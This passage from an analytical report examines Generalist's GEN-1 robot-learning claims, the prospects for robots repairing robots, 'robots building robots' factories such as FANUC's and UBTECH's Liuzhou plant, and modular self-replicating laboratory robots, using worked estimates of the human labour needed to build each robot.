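| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | over 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | over 100 |

GEN-0 is the company's model from November 2025, and the model without pretraining is a version of GEN-0 that learned each task from scratch. Generalist leads its announcement with an average improvement from 64 to 99 per cent. Those figures are the averages of these three rows, so the claim seems to be based on three tasks.

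A robot with a true success rate of 99 per cent would complete 200 services in a row only about 13 per cent of the time. The real rate may therefore be slightly higher, or the video may show the best of several runs. If all 200 services succeeded in a single planned test, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was at least 98.5 per cent. But the robot could have run "without intervention" and still failed some services, by botching one vacuum and moving on to the next. Generalist doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 99 per cent.

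Nobody outside the company appears to have measured the success rate. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes the figures to Generalist and adds no test of its own. The best outside evidence is a live demonstration in June 2026 at Automate, a trade fair in Chicago, where the company serviced vacuums with arms made by Flexiv. Mitchell (2026), a venture capitalist who invests in robotics, describes the demonstration in *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* but doesn't say how many attempts succeeded or failed.

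The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* points out that box folding is the only task on which Generalist compared GEN-1 directly with another company's model. It also asks how many of the tasks Generalist tried reached 99 per cent. Generalist acknowledges that some did not but gives no number. For repair work, that number matters more than the score on any one task, because a mechanic needs hundreds of skills. If one task in five reaches 99 per cent, most repairs will include a step that the robot does badly.

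### Learning from people's hands

Generalist collected GEN-1's half a million hours of training data by paying people to wear "data hands" at home or at work. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes these as pincers that record images and small movements while the person does a manual task.

The approach builds on the Universal Manipulation Interface, a research project at the Toyota Research Institute, Columbia and Stanford in which people worked with handheld grippers with GoPro cameras attached. Generalist makes both the wearable device and the robot's gripper, so it can keep the two similar. The robot can then roughly copy the movements a person makes with the device.

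During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next movement in these recordings. Generalist then trains it on about one hour of robot data for each task, and uses RL and human guidance. The company says that the pretraining data contains no robot data, so the model has to learn both the task and the robot's body in this second stage.

This claim seems to conflict with Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which credits "data collection devices and robots" for the company's data, though the robots may have supplied only the data for individual tasks. "Trained from scratch" is also slightly too strong. Andrew Barry, Generalist's chief technology officer, said in Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026) that about 1 per cent of the model's parameters come from elsewhere, because removing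 them made an earlier version worse.

The announced figure of one hour of robot data may also exclude much of the teaching. Generalist engineer Samantha Castellanos told Mitchell that for a later project, in which robots used tools such as a screwdriver or a vegetable peeler as hands, people recorded two to 80 hours of data per task with wearable devices. The robots then added four to about 80 minutes. If GEN-1's tasks needed similar preparation, people could have spent many times longer than the announced hour teaching each skill.

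Wearable devices have two advantages over teleoperation. The first is that they need less equipment. A teleoperator needs a working robot, power and space, whereas someone with a pair of pincers can record in any kitchen or workshop. The second is that people move more naturally with the device. When they steer a robot, they usually can't feel the contact, they see it poorly, and the robot responds with a delay. But teleoperation records from the robot's own joints and cameras, so every recorded movement is one the robot can make. A person wearing pincers may reach around an obstacle in a way that the robot's elbow doesn't allow.

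Ordinary video of people is far more plentiful than either, but a video of someone pulling off a pad doesn't record how far the fingers closed or exactly where the hand was in space. A model has to estimate both from the picture, then work out the equivalent for a two-fingered gripper. Barry thinks the sources can be combined, with YouTube video providing broad knowledge and wearable data adding recordings closer to what the robot will see.

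People's mistakes also end up in the data. Barry said Generalist had accidentally taught robots to miss an object before picking it up, because the people who recorded the task had often missed and tried again. Fixing a skill can be quick, though. When a robot failed to stuff a hose into a foam pad, Barry spent about two hours recording the missing action and trained the model overnight, and the robot could do it the next day.

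### What the scaling results show

The strongest evidence that pretraining helped with the vacuum job is the rise from 2 to 50 per cent, because Generalist describes this as a comparison of the same model with and without pretraining. The rise from 50 to 99 per cent is harder to explain. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the company nearly doubled its data from 270,000 hours, used more computing power, and changed both its training methods and the way it runs the model. Any of these changes could have caused most of the improvement.

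Generalist studied the effect of data more carefully with GEN-0. It pretrained models on different amounts of data, trained each on the same 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next movement in recordings they had not seen. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the prediction error, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). With an invented α of 0.1, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7 per cent, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. A power law therefore predicts steady improvement, but it may be very expensive.

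The company also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and more pretraining raised GEN-0's success rates there too. Pretraining helped a great deal when the model had 5.6 hours of task data, but the best results, up to 99 per cent in some cases, came from models with all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data.

The law only partly predicts what robots will be able to do. It predicts errors in matching recorded movements, and a small error can be harmless when folding a shirt but ruin a screw thread. It also held only for large enough models. Models with one billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early on, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. Generalist found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount, which a formula with D as its only variable can't capture. A model with a higher prediction error could also be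 a better starting point for RL if it had learned several good ways to do a task, because it had more options to try.

### From servicing to repair

Taking off a pad is closer to changing a car's oil than to finding out why the car won't start, though Ars Technica's headline describes GEN-1 as "fixing vacuums" and Mitchell writes that the robots at Automate "repair" them. The task is set in advance, each vacuum presumably arrives in working order, and the 200th looks much like the first.

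If a humanoid's elbow starts to droop, its own sensors will probably detect the fault, because the elbow motor draws more current to hold the same load or runs hotter than it did last month. Factories already monitor robots this way. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial arms, sells a service that collects such data and warns customers about parts that are likely to fail. The difficulty is choosing the threshold for a warning. In an invented example, a robot has one real fault every 500 hours, and a monitor that checks it every hour raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. That produces about five false alarms for every fault, and if each leads someone to open a healthy elbow, the monitor may cause more work than it saves.

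The next job is to locate the fault. A worn gearbox, a dry bearing, a dragging cable or a bad sensor can make the motor draw more current, or make it appear to. Software can learn to distinguish these faults using vibration and current measurements, but researchers usually train it on parts deliberately damaged in a laboratory, and it may misdiagnose, with high confidence, kinds of damage missing from its training data. A mechanic would also move the elbow by hand, listen to it, or swap in a part known to be good, and a robot could do the same. If each test rules out half of the remaining causes, five tests are enough to find the fault among 32 equally likely causes. Someone still has to list the possible causes, and a loose connector that fails only when the arm is raised may pass every bench test.

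Taking a machine apart is easier if it doesn't have to work again. Apple's Daisy, an automated line for recycling iPhones, can take apart up to 200 phones an hour, but it punches the screws out instead of unscrewing them. A repair robot has to leave the housing, threads and cables usable. There is some evidence that robots can do the gentler parts of this job. Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, including removing a vacuum pad, according to IoT Tech News, and Epoch AI reports that Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 removed power, USB and network cables from the front panel of a computer. These connectors were all within easy reach.

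The best-known example of a robot replacing a part is UBTECH's Walker S2, which changes its own battery. In a video the company released in July 2025, the robot walks up to a charging station, reaches behind itself, pulls out an empty battery and pushes in a charged one. UBTECH says this takes about three minutes, while a second battery keeps the robot running. People no longer have to change the battery, and the video shows that a robot can swap a heavy part on its own body. But engineers designed the battery to slide in and out, and the station is in a known place. The robot also doesn't have to find a fault, undo screws or reconnect cables.

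Reassembly is harder to automate than removal because parts have to line up. In February 2026, Epoch AI assessed a similar job, connecting cables inside a PC case, and found that no robot had attempted the whole task. In more accessible settings, researchers' robots had inserted four types of rigid connector with 100 per cent success, taking 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claimed 99 per cent reliability and human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. The assessment predates GEN-1, but later results still fall short of the whole task. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Foxconn reported that robots plugged in cables on server trays with 90 to 95 per cent success, but a tray is much more open than the inside of a robot's elbow.

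The repaired elbow also needs calibration. A new motor or joint sensor may have a slightly different zero position, so the robot believes its elbow is straight when it is half a degree off. With 40 centimetres between elbow and gripper, that moves the gripper by about 3.5 millimetres, too much for driving a small screw. To correct this, the robot can move its gripper to a series of positions in front of a camera. Software then looks for the joint corrections δ that minimise

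Σ ‖yᵢ − f(qᵢ + δ)‖²

where qᵢ is the list of joint angles that the robot reports in position i, f calculates where the gripper should be at those angles, and yᵢ is where the camera sees it. This method is well established for industrial arms, and people can automate it almost completely. It is probably the step where robots need the least help, provided that the camera itself is in the right place and the arm isn't bent.

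Finally, the repair has to be tested. The repaired robot can lift a known weight through a fixed set of movements while its motor currents are compared with those of a healthy robot. This would catch an elbow that still droops but might miss an intermittent fault. If a loose wire causes a fault once every 50 hours on average, a two-hour test will miss it about 96 per cent of the time.

There is some evidence for every step, but it comes from different robots working on different machines. No published demonstration appears to show a robot finding an unknown fault in another robot, repairing it, and confirming the repair with a successful test.

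### Stripped screws and replaceable forearms

A repeated service job suits the way these models learn. An hour of robot data for the vacuum job can save work on thousands of vacuums. An unusual fault may happen once in the life of a fleet, so teaching a robot to fix it could take longer than having a person fix it.

Damaged fasteners cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a screw's head is stripped, the bit slips, and pressing harder may free the screw or destroy what is left of the slot. If the thread has seized, too much torque can snap the screw and leave half of it in the hole. A mechanic might then drill out the remains and cut a new thread, which takes other tools and could ruin the part. Each choice depends on how the screw has responded so far, and a camera shows little of that. Demonstrations are also hard to collect, because each screw is damaged differently and can be removed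 only once.

Models that can improvise might handle some of these cases. Barry told Automated about a test in which someone knocked a washer out of position in the robot's grip, and the robot turned it round in mid-air with its other hand. He believes this movement wasn't in the training data but says he can't prove it, because there is now too much data to watch. Recovering a washer is useful in a repair, where parts often slip, but it doesn't require the robot to diagnose a fault. Improvising on a seized screw could also make the damage worse.

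Manufacturers can avoid many of these problems by designing robots for repair. If a forearm comes off as a unit, with one connector and four screws that stay in their holes, the robot doing the repair only has to trace the fault to the forearm. Guide pins can line up the new forearm, which can store its own calibration values. Some laboratory robots made of identical modules can even replace their own modules. Castellanos makes a similar case for Generalist's simple gripper, arguing that a production line stops for only two minutes if a worker can change a finger in that time.

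Replaceable units have drawbacks. Their connectors and guide pins add weight and can fail too, and the factory has to keep complete forearms in stock. It also has to repair or scrap the faulty forearm. At a bench, the forearm is easier to reach and nobody is waiting for it, but the worn gearbox inside still needs a mechanic. Scrapping the forearm avoids the repair work, but the factory then has to produce more parts.

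### How much work upkeep takes

Suppose a robot works for F hours between failures and each repair takes R hours of robot work. The share of all working time that robots spend on repairs is then

u = R / F

If robots run for 500 hours between failures and each repair takes 10 robot-hours, repairs take 2 per cent of their working time. Working time includes time spent on repairs, because the robots doing them wear out too. At 50 hours between failures, the share rises to 20 per cent, and at 10 hours the robots would spend all their working time repairing each other.

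Robots also lose working time while they are broken. If one robot starts on each repair immediately, then at 500 hours between failures about 2 per cent of the fleet is broken, another 2 per cent is repairing it, and 96 per cent is free for other work. At 50 hours, a sixth is broken, a sixth is repairing, and two thirds is free. Waiting for spare parts would leave fewer robots free.

Ten robot-hours is not a long repair for current robots. If they are 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, as UBTECH estimates for the Walker S2 on some jobs, a technician would do the same work in three to five hours. If only 65 per cent of repairs work and the rest need a full repeat, the average repair rises to about 15 robot-hours, and upkeep for a robot that fails every 50 hours rises from 20 to 31 per cent. But replacing a whole forearm might take two hours instead of ten. A robot that failed every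 100 hours would then need the same upkeep as one that failed every 500 and took ten hours to repair.

No maker of humanoids appears to have published how long its robots work between hardware failures. Figure said the forearm was Figure 02's most frequent hardware failure at BMW but gave no count. If "most frequent" means at least two forearm failures and one other failure in the 1,250 hours of running time, the robots averaged at most about 420 hours between failures. Makers of conventional industrial arms often quote tens of thousands of hours, and robots that reliable would need negligible upkeep. But those arms are much simpler than humanoids, and the quoted figures often assume regular maintenance.

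People would still have to do the repairs that robots can't. Suppose robots handle nine failures in ten, and a technician needs five hours for each of the rest. A robot that works for 20,000 hours and fails every 500 hours on average would fail 40 times and need 20 hours of human work. If it failed every 50 hours, it would fail 400 times and need 200 hours, in addition to the human hours it took to build the robot.

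## Factories where robots help to make robots

In January 1981, FANUC, then called Fujitsu Fanuc, opened a factory near Lake Yamanaka in Japan where industrial robots helped make other industrial robots. These robots followed fixed programs and did not learn. In September 2026, UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, southern China, which it promotes with the slogan "robots building robots". UBTECH uses humanoids there, but their work seems simpler than what FANUC's programmed robots did in the plant it opened in 1998.

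### FANUC's unattended shifts

Japan's government took an interest in self-reproducing factories several years before FANUC built one. According to Freitas and Merkle, the trade ministry supported a study from 1973 to 1976 of a factory that would run day and night with ten people, in place of a conventional one with about 750 workers. Its goals included "expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction". The study led to a seven-year research programme with a budget of 12 billion yen, or about $57 million.

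FANUC's plant cost $38 million. Small computers controlled the robots, and nobody was there for one or two of the three daily shifts. FANUC expected to produce $70 million worth of goods in the first year with 100 people, and $300 million worth within five years with 200 people and some of the plant's own robots. An ordinary machine factory would have needed more than ten times as many people for the same output. These were forecasts, and Freitas and Merkle don't report what the plant achieved. The output included other electronic equipment, so we can't use it to calculate the labour needed to build each robot.

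Freitas and Merkle describe the 100 people as "supervisory personnel" but don't list their jobs. Unattended shifts usually depend on work that people do beforehand. At a machine-tool company in Leicester, England, for example, an operator set up two machines at 6 pm, checked them at 9 pm and left them running unattended until 7 am.

Unattended shifts can still save a lot of labour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people work an eight-hour day and the factory makes ten robots, so each robot takes 80 hours of human work. If the machines make another 20 robots overnight, the same 800 hours are spread over 30 robots, or about 27 hours each. The saving is smaller if the day staff have to prepare extra parts for the night or fix mistakes made overnight.

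FANUC's first attempt failed commercially, and the company eventually shut the plant down. Freitas and Merkle don't say when or why it failed. In a new plant that opened in April 1998, a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots. It had a 3D vision sensor and used six force sensors to correct errors in position. Elsewhere in the factory, an automated warehouse system supplied the automatic assembly of larger robots.

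Freitas and Merkle conclude that the robots in this factory are effectively self-replicating, given parts, but their evidence doesn't quite support this. The two-armed robot made smaller robots, and Freitas and Merkle don't mention which machine made the two-armed robot. Under Gitik's definition, the factory's machines would have to make that one too. The conclusion also depends heavily on the parts being supplied, although other companies had automated some of the work of making parts. Yamazaki Mazak, a machine tool maker, used its automated machining systems to cut components for the machines in those systems.

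Wiring was harder to automate. Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 that people still did most of the wire routing and sensor fitting, and that engineers had to develop and debug each automated assembly process for a particular product. That effort can be worthwhile for a company that makes many similar arms, such as FANUC, which built its millionth robot in 2023. A humanoid has many more joints and cables than an industrial arm, and its design may change every year.

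### Who does the work at Liuzhou

UBTECH's factory opened on 12 September 2026 and makes two series of industrial humanoids, the two-legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr. The most detailed account is by two reporters for Shenzhen News, 张 and 刘 (2026), in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* ("One every ten minutes, robots making robots"). Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* covers much of the same ground in English, using UBTECH's own statement. Together with other press reports, they give this division of work:

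| Stage | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading pallets and feeding the line | Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 humanoids | work with the robots |
| Moving parts between areas | guided vehicles, driverless forklifts, carts | not mentioned |
| Final assembly | collaborative arms, lifting aids, rotating benches | do part of the work |
| Driving screws | a tightening system, collaborative arms | tighten screws with help from the arms |
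| Testing | a lighting tunnel for checking the surface | not mentioned |
| Storage | an automated warehouse for 112 robots | not mentioned |

The humanoids unstack boxes, move them and load materials. According to 张 and 刘, they can cope with boxes that have shifted or are stacked differently from last time. This is useful work, and a conventional arm that only repeated a list of positions would have trouble with it. But the humanoids only move the new robot's parts and don't join them. Every report that names a model for this work names a Cruzr, and none mentions the two-legged Walker working in the factory.

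For final assembly, UBTECH has replaced the usual moving line with benches that rotate 360 degrees. The half-built robot stays in one place while the bench brings each side of it within reach, and the factory can build different models at the same time. UBTECH's equipment list suggests that people work at these benches. It includes collaborative arms, which can work next to people without a fence, and lifting aids, which Global Times calls "power-assist manipulators". These aids usually carry the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it into place.

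Each humanoid needs more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types. The tightening system supplies the right screw, sets the torque and records the result, but 张 and 刘 don't explain who or what holds the screwdriver. Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, a Vietnamese report, describes collaborative arms helping workers to tighten screws. Recording each result matters because if one screw in 10,000 went in badly unnoticed, about 18 per cent of robots would leave the factory with at least one bad screw.

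Other reports disagree about how much of the assembly robots do. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, cites company officials as saying that robots with 3D cameras, force sensors and touch sensors pick up small components and install them. *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, in Turkey's Sözcü, says the slogan doesn't mean that humanoids assemble other humanoids from start to finish. It reports, without naming a source, that people and special-purpose machines still do much of the precise assembly.

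UBTECH stated, according to Global Times, that the humanoids handle materials and the collaborative arms do final assembly. This settles most of the disagreement, because a company that advertises "robots building robots" would have good reason to mention a humanoid that installed parts. Khaama Press's description may also be accurate, because it refers only to "robots" at that point, and a collaborative arm can have cameras and force sensors. The humanoids might install a few parts that UBTECH's statement leaves out, but there is no good evidence that they do.

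Training elsewhere in the city also suggests that humanoids were not ready for much assembly. In April 2026, People's Daily Online's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi* described a centre in Liuzhou where 120 industrial humanoids were learning factory jobs. One was practising how to pick up a small screw with two fingers. At a nearby car plant, 11 of UBTECH's Walker S1 robots were practising moving bins and sorting parts.

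Neither UBTECH's statement nor any of the press reports gives the number of people who work at the factory. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) mentions only that the robots operate "alongside human staff". This is the most important missing number, because it is needed to work out how much human labour goes into each robot. At six robots an hour, every 100 people on shift would add about 17 hours of human work per robot.

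### A robot every ten minutes

Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) reports that the factory can make 10,000 robots a year, one every ten minutes. 张 and 刘 make clear that these are design figures. At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, so the factory could reach its annual target with one shift a day.

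UBTECH would need many more customers to use this capacity. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. At the design rate, Liuzhou could make that many in 19 or 20 eight-hour shifts. If the factory kept a full staff of 100 people working 40 hours a week but made robots only as fast as UBTECH sold them in that period, it would use about 113 human hours per robot instead of the planned 17.

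The factory finishes a robot every ten minutes, but each robot takes much longer to make. Global Times reports that testing alone takes more than four hours, so the factory must test at least 24 robots at once to finish one every ten minutes. Assuming each screw takes five seconds to drive, a robot's 2,000 screws take almost three hours, so about 17 screwdrivers have to work at the same time. Some of the screws may already be in place when the joints arrive from suppliers.

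A factory can shorten the interval between finished robots simply by adding benches and people. If it doubles both, robots come out twice as often, but each one takes as much human work as before.

The same distinction matters for Leju Robotics, another Chinese company. China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026) reports that Leju's pilot line can assemble its Roban 2, a robot for research and education, in two hours and make 500 to 1,000 a year. At two hours each, 1,000 robots would take 2,000 hours, about a year of single shifts. So the two hours are probably also the interval between finished robots, and we can't infer from them how many people work on the line.

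Leju plans to mass-produce the robot in Foshan, on a line with 24 assembly stages and 77 inspections. If each stage took 30 minutes and had one worker, a robot would leave the line every 30 minutes. Each robot would spend 12 hours on the line and require 12 hours of human work. If machines took over half of the stages, the human work would fall to six hours per robot, but robots would still leave the line every 30 minutes. The inspections would add about two and a half hours of human work per robot if each took a person two minutes.

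Figure announced similar plans in March 2025 for its own factory, BotQ. The first line would be able to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and Figure said its robots would help build more. As with Liuzhou, the capacity doesn't show how much of the work the robots would do.

A factory's output rate doesn't show whether it can reproduce itself. A car plant can make a car every minute without any car helping to build another, while a workshop that took a year to make one complete copy of itself would be self-reproducing. Freitas and Merkle give the example of a company called Science Network, which designed an assembly plant to make small factories in shipping containers. The plant had a stated capacity of 1,872 factories a year, and there were more than 700 kinds, including ones for making machine tools, ball bearings and electrical generators. Freitas and Merkle thought it plausible that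 the plant could make everything needed for a second assembly plant, but they found nothing in the literature about whether it could.

### Human hours per robot

Human hours per robot are a better measure of progress. If the chosen part of the supply chain would take people B hours for each robot, and robots do a share c of that work, the human hours left are

H = (1 − c) × B

Take the earlier invented example of a robot that needs 1,000 hours of human work, 100 of them in final assembly. The table shows how many human hours are left at three values of c:

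| Share done by robots (c) | Final assembly alone | Whole chain, with robots only in final assembly | Whole chain, with robots at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 500 |
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 901 | 10 |

If robots do 99 per cent of final assembly, building the same robot takes one hour of human work in the factory, out of 901 over the whole supply chain. The total falls to ten hours only if robots also do 99 per cent of the work at the suppliers, many of which have no humanoids.

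A few percentage points also make more difference when c is already high. Raising c from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the human work per robot to a fifth, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the remaining work to a tenth, although robots take over far fewer hours. After that second rise, the same number of workers could make ten times as many robots, if the supply of materials and machines grew as fast.

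A percentage for self-replication is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which parts of the production process it covers. In 1995, Raj Reddy, who headed the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the goals that would be technologically feasible in 20 years. FANUC's first factory might have come close to that if its forecasts were right and we count only the labour inside the building. No robot factory is close to 95% if we count the whole supply chain.

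We can apply the formula to Liuzhou only with guesses. Suppose that moving materials accounts for 10 per cent of the 100 human hours in final assembly, and that the humanoids do all of it. They would save ten hours per robot, leaving 90 in the factory and 990 over the whole chain. The collaborative arms, the tightening system and the automated warehouse would also save labour, and might well save more than the humanoids. The figure for human hours per robot combines the savings from all these machines, so UBTECH would have to report the humanoids' share separately for us to judge their contribution.

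The price of a robot gives a rough upper limit for B. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH earned 590 million yuan from the 921 full-size robots, or about 640,000 yuan each. If an hour of labour cost 50 yuan on average (an invented figure), that price could pay for at most 12,800 hours along the whole chain. Unless UBTECH or its suppliers sell at a loss, the true number must be lower because the price also covers energy, equipment and profit.

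Most of those hours are probably outside the factory. UBTECH's vice president, Pang Jianxin, told Global Times that without China's supply chain it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce the complex components at a competitive cost. In one early case, humanoids are moving into that chain themselves. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that the chipmaker Texas Instruments, which supplies components for UBTECH's robots, has bought Walker S2 robots for its semiconductor plants. If the robots did useful work there, they would save some of the labour that goes into making chips for later robots. For now, MERICS describes UBTECH's partnerships of this kind as pilots and tests.

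### Counting the robots' share fairly

The share c has to measure the human labour that robots replace, not the time they spend working. Suppose people do 50 of the 100 hours of assembly and robots do the rest at half human speed, which is about the best speed UBTECH has claimed for its Walker S2. The robots would work for 100 hours, so a company that compared working times could report that they did two thirds of the work, although they replaced only half of the human labour.

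Counting tasks is just as misleading. If robots do 18 of the 20 tasks in an assembly process, their share by that count is 90 per cent. But if the other two tasks are routing cables and finding faults, they may account for half of the labour.

B can also change when engineers redesign the robot. Suppose a new model takes 60 hours to assemble instead of 100, mainly because it has fewer screws and cables. Robots drove many of those screws, so their share of the work falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but the human hours also fall, from 50 to 36. If the company published only the robots' share, this improvement would look like a decline.

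The formula also leaves out the people who look after the robots. Let p be the speed of a robot compared with a person and k the number of robots that one person can supervise and maintain. The robots need cB/p hours to do their share, so the full cost in human hours is

H = (1 − c)B + cB / (pk)

If B is 100 hours, robots work at half human speed, and one person supervises 20 robots, then a 50 per cent robot share leaves people with 50 hours of assembly and adds five hours of supervision. At 90 per cent, people do ten hours of assembly and nine of supervision. At 99 per cent, they do only one hour of assembly but almost ten hours of supervision, so each robot takes about 11 human hours. FANUC's plan for 100 "supervisory personnel" in a factory with no one on the night shift fits this pattern.

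At that point, automating the last hour of assembly would make little difference, and the company would gain more by making its robots faster or more reliable. If the robots worked as fast as a person, supervision would fall to about five hours per robot, and to one hour if one person could also look after 100 robots instead of 20.

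## Modular robots that have copied themselves

At Liuzhou and in FANUC's plants, robots do part of the work of building other robots. A few small laboratory robots have done all the final assembly of a new robot, because engineers designed them as sets of modules that snap or solder together. People made the modules beforehand.

### Four cubes in two and a half minutes

In *Self-reproducing machines* (2005), Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams describe a robot that builds a copy of itself from cubes. They made the robot at Cornell University with the roboticist Hod Lipson, who led the work. Earlier self-copying machines had worked only in two dimensions or along a track, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

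The robot is a tower of four identical plastic cubes, each about 10 centimetres across. A diagonal cut divides every cube into halves, and a motor swivels one half against the other, so a tower can bend over like an arm. As Weiss reported in Science News, each cube also contains a microprocessor and electromagnets for gripping its neighbours. Cornell's own account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes the copying:

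1. The tower bends over and sets its top cube on the table.
2. The remaining three cubes pick up a new cube from a feeding point and place it on top of the first.
3. They repeat this until both towers are complete. A tower can't reach across another of the same height, so the new one helps by bending and standing itself up.

The process takes about two and a half minutes. Contacts on the table supply the power. People refill the two feeding points but don't otherwise intervene, according to the original caption, reproduced in the blog post *Robotics* (2005). *New Robot Reproduces on Its Own* (Owen, 2005) reports that a tower of three cubes copies itself in just over a minute. Taller towers are harder to build, partly because they can topple.

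Each cube arrives with the complete program for replication already in its microprocessor. In von Neumann's scheme, the parent has to copy its description and pass it to the offspring, but here the supplier has loaded the program in advance. The parent therefore passes on very little information. Even if it had to attach each of the four cubes in one particular orientation out of 24 possible, that would be 4 × log₂ 24, or about 18 bits, roughly as much as two letters of text.

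Lipson's group accepts that this is a weak form of self-replication, and argues that self-replication is always a matter of degree. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), a report on the group's later work, describes a measure that scores a machine lower if its copies are imperfect, it needs special surroundings or outside help, or it is very simple. The cubes would score poorly on the last two counts. In the same project, a computer search found three flat designs that could make complete copies of themselves, but searching for three-dimensional ones was too difficult.

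### Bars that join into larger robots

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), also co-written by Lipson, describes robots built at Columbia University that grow by adding modules. Each module, called a Truss Link, is a bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres. It contains two motors, two batteries and a microcontroller with Wi-Fi. At each end, a magnetic ball turns freely inside its holder, so links can join at many angles. A link detaches by pulling the magnet back inside its shell.

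The team uses "robot metabolism" to mean growth in which a robot may get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and may take in only energy and robot parts. Neither condition requires the robot to control itself, and in every physical experiment a person at a keyboard steered the links or started pre-programmed movements.

In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick. With the stick, it moved about 66 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope, because it took a step every 16 seconds instead of every 36.

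Folding was the hardest step. The team made 37 attempts, adjusting the obstacle and the carpet while the operator learned the controls. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. The attempts don't give a meaningful success rate because the conditions kept changing.

Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat shape with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of them, helped by starting positions chosen to match the physical experiment. No tetrahedron appeared, but the team still concludes that links could "grow" by acting randomly, given enough time. The operator's success shows that the fold is physically possible, but not that random movement would often produce it. With no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance per run is probably below 0.15 per cent, so a tetrahedron would take at least 220 hours of random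 movement on average. Real links might need longer, since the simulated triangle crawled about six times as far per cycle as the real one.

Two other physical experiments tested recovery from damage. In one, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, broke apart and reconnected. Each of the three shapes recovered at least once, but several attempts failed. In the other, a tetrahedron with a walking stick attached itself to a spare link, dropped its "dead" stick, toppled over twice and picked up the spare. This experiment covers a fault that the designers had planned for, since links let go automatically when their batteries run low. Letting go requires a working motor, so a link with a jammed motor would stay attached.

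The experiment closest to reproduction used a platform with a slot. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on top, reached down through the slot and lifted one corner of a triangle joined to a star. The star's free links then shuffled into place and completed a second tetrahedron. Six links weigh about 16.5 newtons and a magnetic joint gives way at about 13.7, so the parent couldn't simply lift the new robot and had to rest its stick on the edge of the slot. The team needed 61 trials to find a set-up that worked, and the last ten produced three tetrahedra. With only ten trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

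### Robots and structures from the same kit

Researchers at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms want robots that can build large structures and speed up the work by building more robots. In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues proposed making both the structures and the robots from small standard blocks called voxels. Their software plans when a robot should add to the structure, build another robot or build a larger robot. As an invented example, suppose a robot places one voxel a minute and needs an hour to build a copy of itself. Working alone, it would place N voxels in N minutes. If it built a copy first, the two robots would finish in 60 + N/2 minutes, so making the copy saves time only if the structure has more than 120 voxels.

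In 2022, the magnetic joints were still too weak. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the centre, said in MIT News' *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures* that the robots were "almost — but not quite" able to make another robot that walks away. In 2024, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld presented a stronger version in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*. Each robot moves like an inchworm and has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. Small heaters melt solder between the modules, and each joint takes about six minutes to melt and set.

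A person hands the first robot one module at a time. The first module placed must contain the new robot's main controller, and someone then connects it to power. As the stack grows, the new robot heats its own joints. When the first robot can no longer reach the top, the new robot bends into a better position and attaches itself to the next module. Alattas, Patel and Sobh (2017) call this self-assisted reproduction in *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems*. The Cornell cubes also do this. It lets a small robot build one as tall as itself, but only if the supplied modules already have working motors.

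The two MIT robots then built a short beam by passing voxels from one to the other. The beam could carry one of the robots. These voxels are aluminium frames without electronics. In a separate strength test, a cube of eight voxels held about 2,000 newtons, the weight of roughly 200 kilograms. The clips between voxels are much weaker when pulled.

### What was copied, and from what

Gitik's condition for self-replication, G(M₀, R₀) = M₀, can be used to state exactly what each robot copied. For the Cornell robot, the set of machines M₀ is the tower, and the resources R₀ are a supply of loose cubes:

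G({tower}, {cubes}) = {tower}

Sets do not record quantities, so it helps to write down the numbers as well:

tower + 4 cubes → 2 towers

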